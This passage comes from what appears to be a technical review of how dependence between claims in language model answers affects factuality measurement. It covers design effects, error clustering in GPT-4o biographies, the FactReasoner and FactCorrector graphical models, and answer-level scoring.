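Dependence also affects how precisely researchers can measure anything about claims, including the share that are true. Seventeen claims from one answer tell them less than 17 claims from different answers. If each answer has $m$ claims and any two claims in it have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average over all claims is larger than it would be for independent claims by a factor called the design effect:

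$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

MACI's medical sample has 33,833 claims in 2,000 answers, about 17 each. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 16 \times 0.1 = 2.6$, so the sample carries about as much information as 13,000 independent claims.

| Correlation within an answer | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 33,833 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 18,800 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 13,000 |
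| 0.3 | 5.8 | 5,800 |
| 1 | 17 | 2,000 |

Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 2.6 makes them 1.6 times as large as they would be if every claim were independent. Unequal answer lengths increase them somewhat further. Coverage is unaffected because it is already measured per answer. Because claims in the same answer can be dependent, researchers who run the tests above should also estimate uncertainty by resampling whole answers, not single claims.

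The formula also helps with planning. For example, 1,700 labels could cover all 17 claims in 100 answers or five claims in each of 340 answers. At a correlation of 0.1, the first plan gives as much information as about 650 independent claims, and the second as much as about 1,200. The second plan still allows tests of dependence between pairs, but it can't show how often every claim in an answer is true.

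### Whether errors cluster or spread

An early mistake might lead a model into further mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this on biographies of 183 people by GPT-4o. Their checker compared each fact with Wikipedia and then, if necessary, with Google results. They wrote each biography as a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for an unsupported fact, and computed how strongly each value correlated with the one $k$ places later. If $d_t$ is the $t$-th value minus the biography's own error rate, the correlation is

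$$r_k = \frac{\sum_t d_t\, d_{t+k}}{\sum_t d_t^2}.$$

The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero between facts farther apart. Zhao and colleagues call the effect weak, but when errors are rare, a small correlation can mean a large relative change. If 9% of facts are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means that the next fact is wrong about 18% of the time after an error and 8% of the time otherwise. This clustering is at least as strong as what Chakrabarti found. Some of it may come from splitting the text into claims, since neighbouring claims often overlap. But the checker also disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of facts, and random labelling errors would make real clustering look weaker.

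The accuracy of the product rule depends heavily on how far the correlation reaches. With ten claims at 0.90 and a correlation of 0.1 that passes only from neighbour to neighbour, 38.5% of answers are entirely true, close to the 34.9% under independence. A correlation of 0.11 between all pairs gave 55%. The design effect for 17 claims is also only about 1.2 when the correlation is confined to neighbours.

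The near-zero values of $r_k$ at greater distances don't rule out the more damaging kind of dependence, where errors are concentrated in the harder biographies. The formula subtracts each biography's own error rate, which removes any difference between easy and hard biographies. The values could be the same if half of the biographies had 2% errors and half had 30%. They therefore measure only how errors cluster within a biography, but a filter also has to handle differences in difficulty between biographies.

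Zhao and colleagues also put an error in the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue from there.

| First sentence | Facts supported in first sentence | In second sentence | In all later sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o wrote it | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| With planted errors | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The planted errors hardly affected the claims that followed. This is evidence against one error causing the next, but two errors can still share a cause. A model that confuses two people may get both the birth date and the career wrong, and editing the date in an otherwise correct biography doesn't recreate that confusion.

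The share of supported facts in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at a target length of 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. Support in a 200-word section on a person's career stayed at about 92.5% however much the model had written before it, so the length of the preceding text did not cause the drop. Spreading 400 words over two topics instead of one raised support by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably. If so, length is a source of difficulty that a verifier could take into account, but not when it receives only the question and a single claim.

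The effect of a claim's position in the answer is less clear. Vazhentsev and colleagues found no systematic rise in the share of false claims towards the end of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about little-known subjects, although they cite three earlier studies that did find one. The accuracy of their detectors didn't decline towards the end either. In GPT-4o's biographies, by contrast, the first sentence was clearly more reliable than the rest. The biographies were longer, with about 60 facts after the first sentence, while the groups with enough data in the other study had at most 12 claims per answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues had also removed the 21% of claims in this dataset that weren't self-contained, which could have changed the pattern.

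Errors can cluster strongly even when the error rate is flat across positions. If they come in runs that start at random places, the runs average out over many answers.

### Linking claims through shared evidence

Instead of testing for dependence, a fact-checker can build it into the model. FactReasoner, the system by Marinescu and colleagues, does this with a graphical model, a probability distribution made of small factors that each involve one or two variables:

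$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_j f_j(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ assigns true or false to every variable and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is one variable for each claim and one for each passage retrieved from Wikipedia or Google. A claim starts at 0.5 and a passage from a reliable source at 0.99. A language model then decides whether a passage entails or contradicts a claim, and its confidence sets the strength of the factor between them.

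In one example, a passage entails a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9, which gives the claim a probability of 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59.

Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on the 157 ChatGPT biographies, using Llama-3.1-70B to judge the relations. Annotators had found about 20 supported claims per biography. F1 combines the share of "supported" verdicts that are right with the share of supported claims the system finds. The last column shows the average error in the estimated share of supported claims.

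| Evidence used for each claim | Claims found supported | F1 | Error in share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only passages retrieved for that claim | 13 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| All passages retrieved for the answer | 19 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| All passages and the relations between them | 19 | 0.83 | 0.11 |

Pooling the evidence made a large difference, because a passage retrieved for one claim often shows whether another is true. But the gain depended on judging the relations accurately, and with a much smaller relation model, pooling lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.53. Pooling also requires many more judgments. With 31 claims and three passages for each, the first version needs 93 judgments, the second needs up to 2,883, and the third needs up to 8,649 more for the pairs of passages.

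The graph has no direct links between claims, which can affect one another only through a passage they share. At the default settings, the resulting dependence is very weak. If one passage entails two claims with a strength of 0.9 each, the graph gives each claim a probability of 0.887. The probability that both are true is 0.792, compared with 0.787 if they were independent. Because the passage is almost certainly true, learning that one claim is false lowers the probability of the other only slightly. The improvement in the table therefore comes mostly from giving each claim more evidence. If two claims concern an invented trial and no passage mentions it, the graph leaves both at 0.5 and treats them as independent.

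*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same graph to repair answers. In one example, the graph has five claims, eight passages and 19 relations. The system gives a language model the false claims and every passage connected to them, and flags for removal a claim it couldn't verify. The estimated share of supported claims rises from 0.42 to 0.93, by FactReasoner's own measure.

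### One score for a whole answer

A graph like FactReasoner's defines a probability for every combination of claims, so it could in principle give the chance that all of them are true. Marinescu and colleagues use only each claim's separate probability, and count the claim as supported if that probability is above 0.5.

Averaging is a common way to get one score for an answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) divide methods by how they split an answer, score the parts and combine the scores. To combine the scores, they describe simple averaging and filtering out doubtful claims first. They also test scores from graphs that connect each claim to the sampled answers that entail it, using measures such as how central the claim is in the network. Simply averaging how strongly the sampled answers entail a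 claim worked as well as the graph-based scores or better.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* likewise defines an answer's factuality as the average of its claims' labels. The expected value of that average equals the average of the claims' probabilities, however the claims depend on one another, so the probabilities are easy to combine. For the same reason, good answer-level calibration, measured this way, is not evidence that the claims are independent.

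Dependence still affects how far a single answer can stray from its average score. If all $N$ claims have a probability of $p$ and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the share of true claims has a variance of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big],$$

which contains the design effect again. For 17 claims at 0.90, the standard deviation is 7 percentage points under independence and 12 with a correlation of 0.1. A reader who learns that an answer is "90% reliable" should in the second case be less surprised to find four or five false claims in it.
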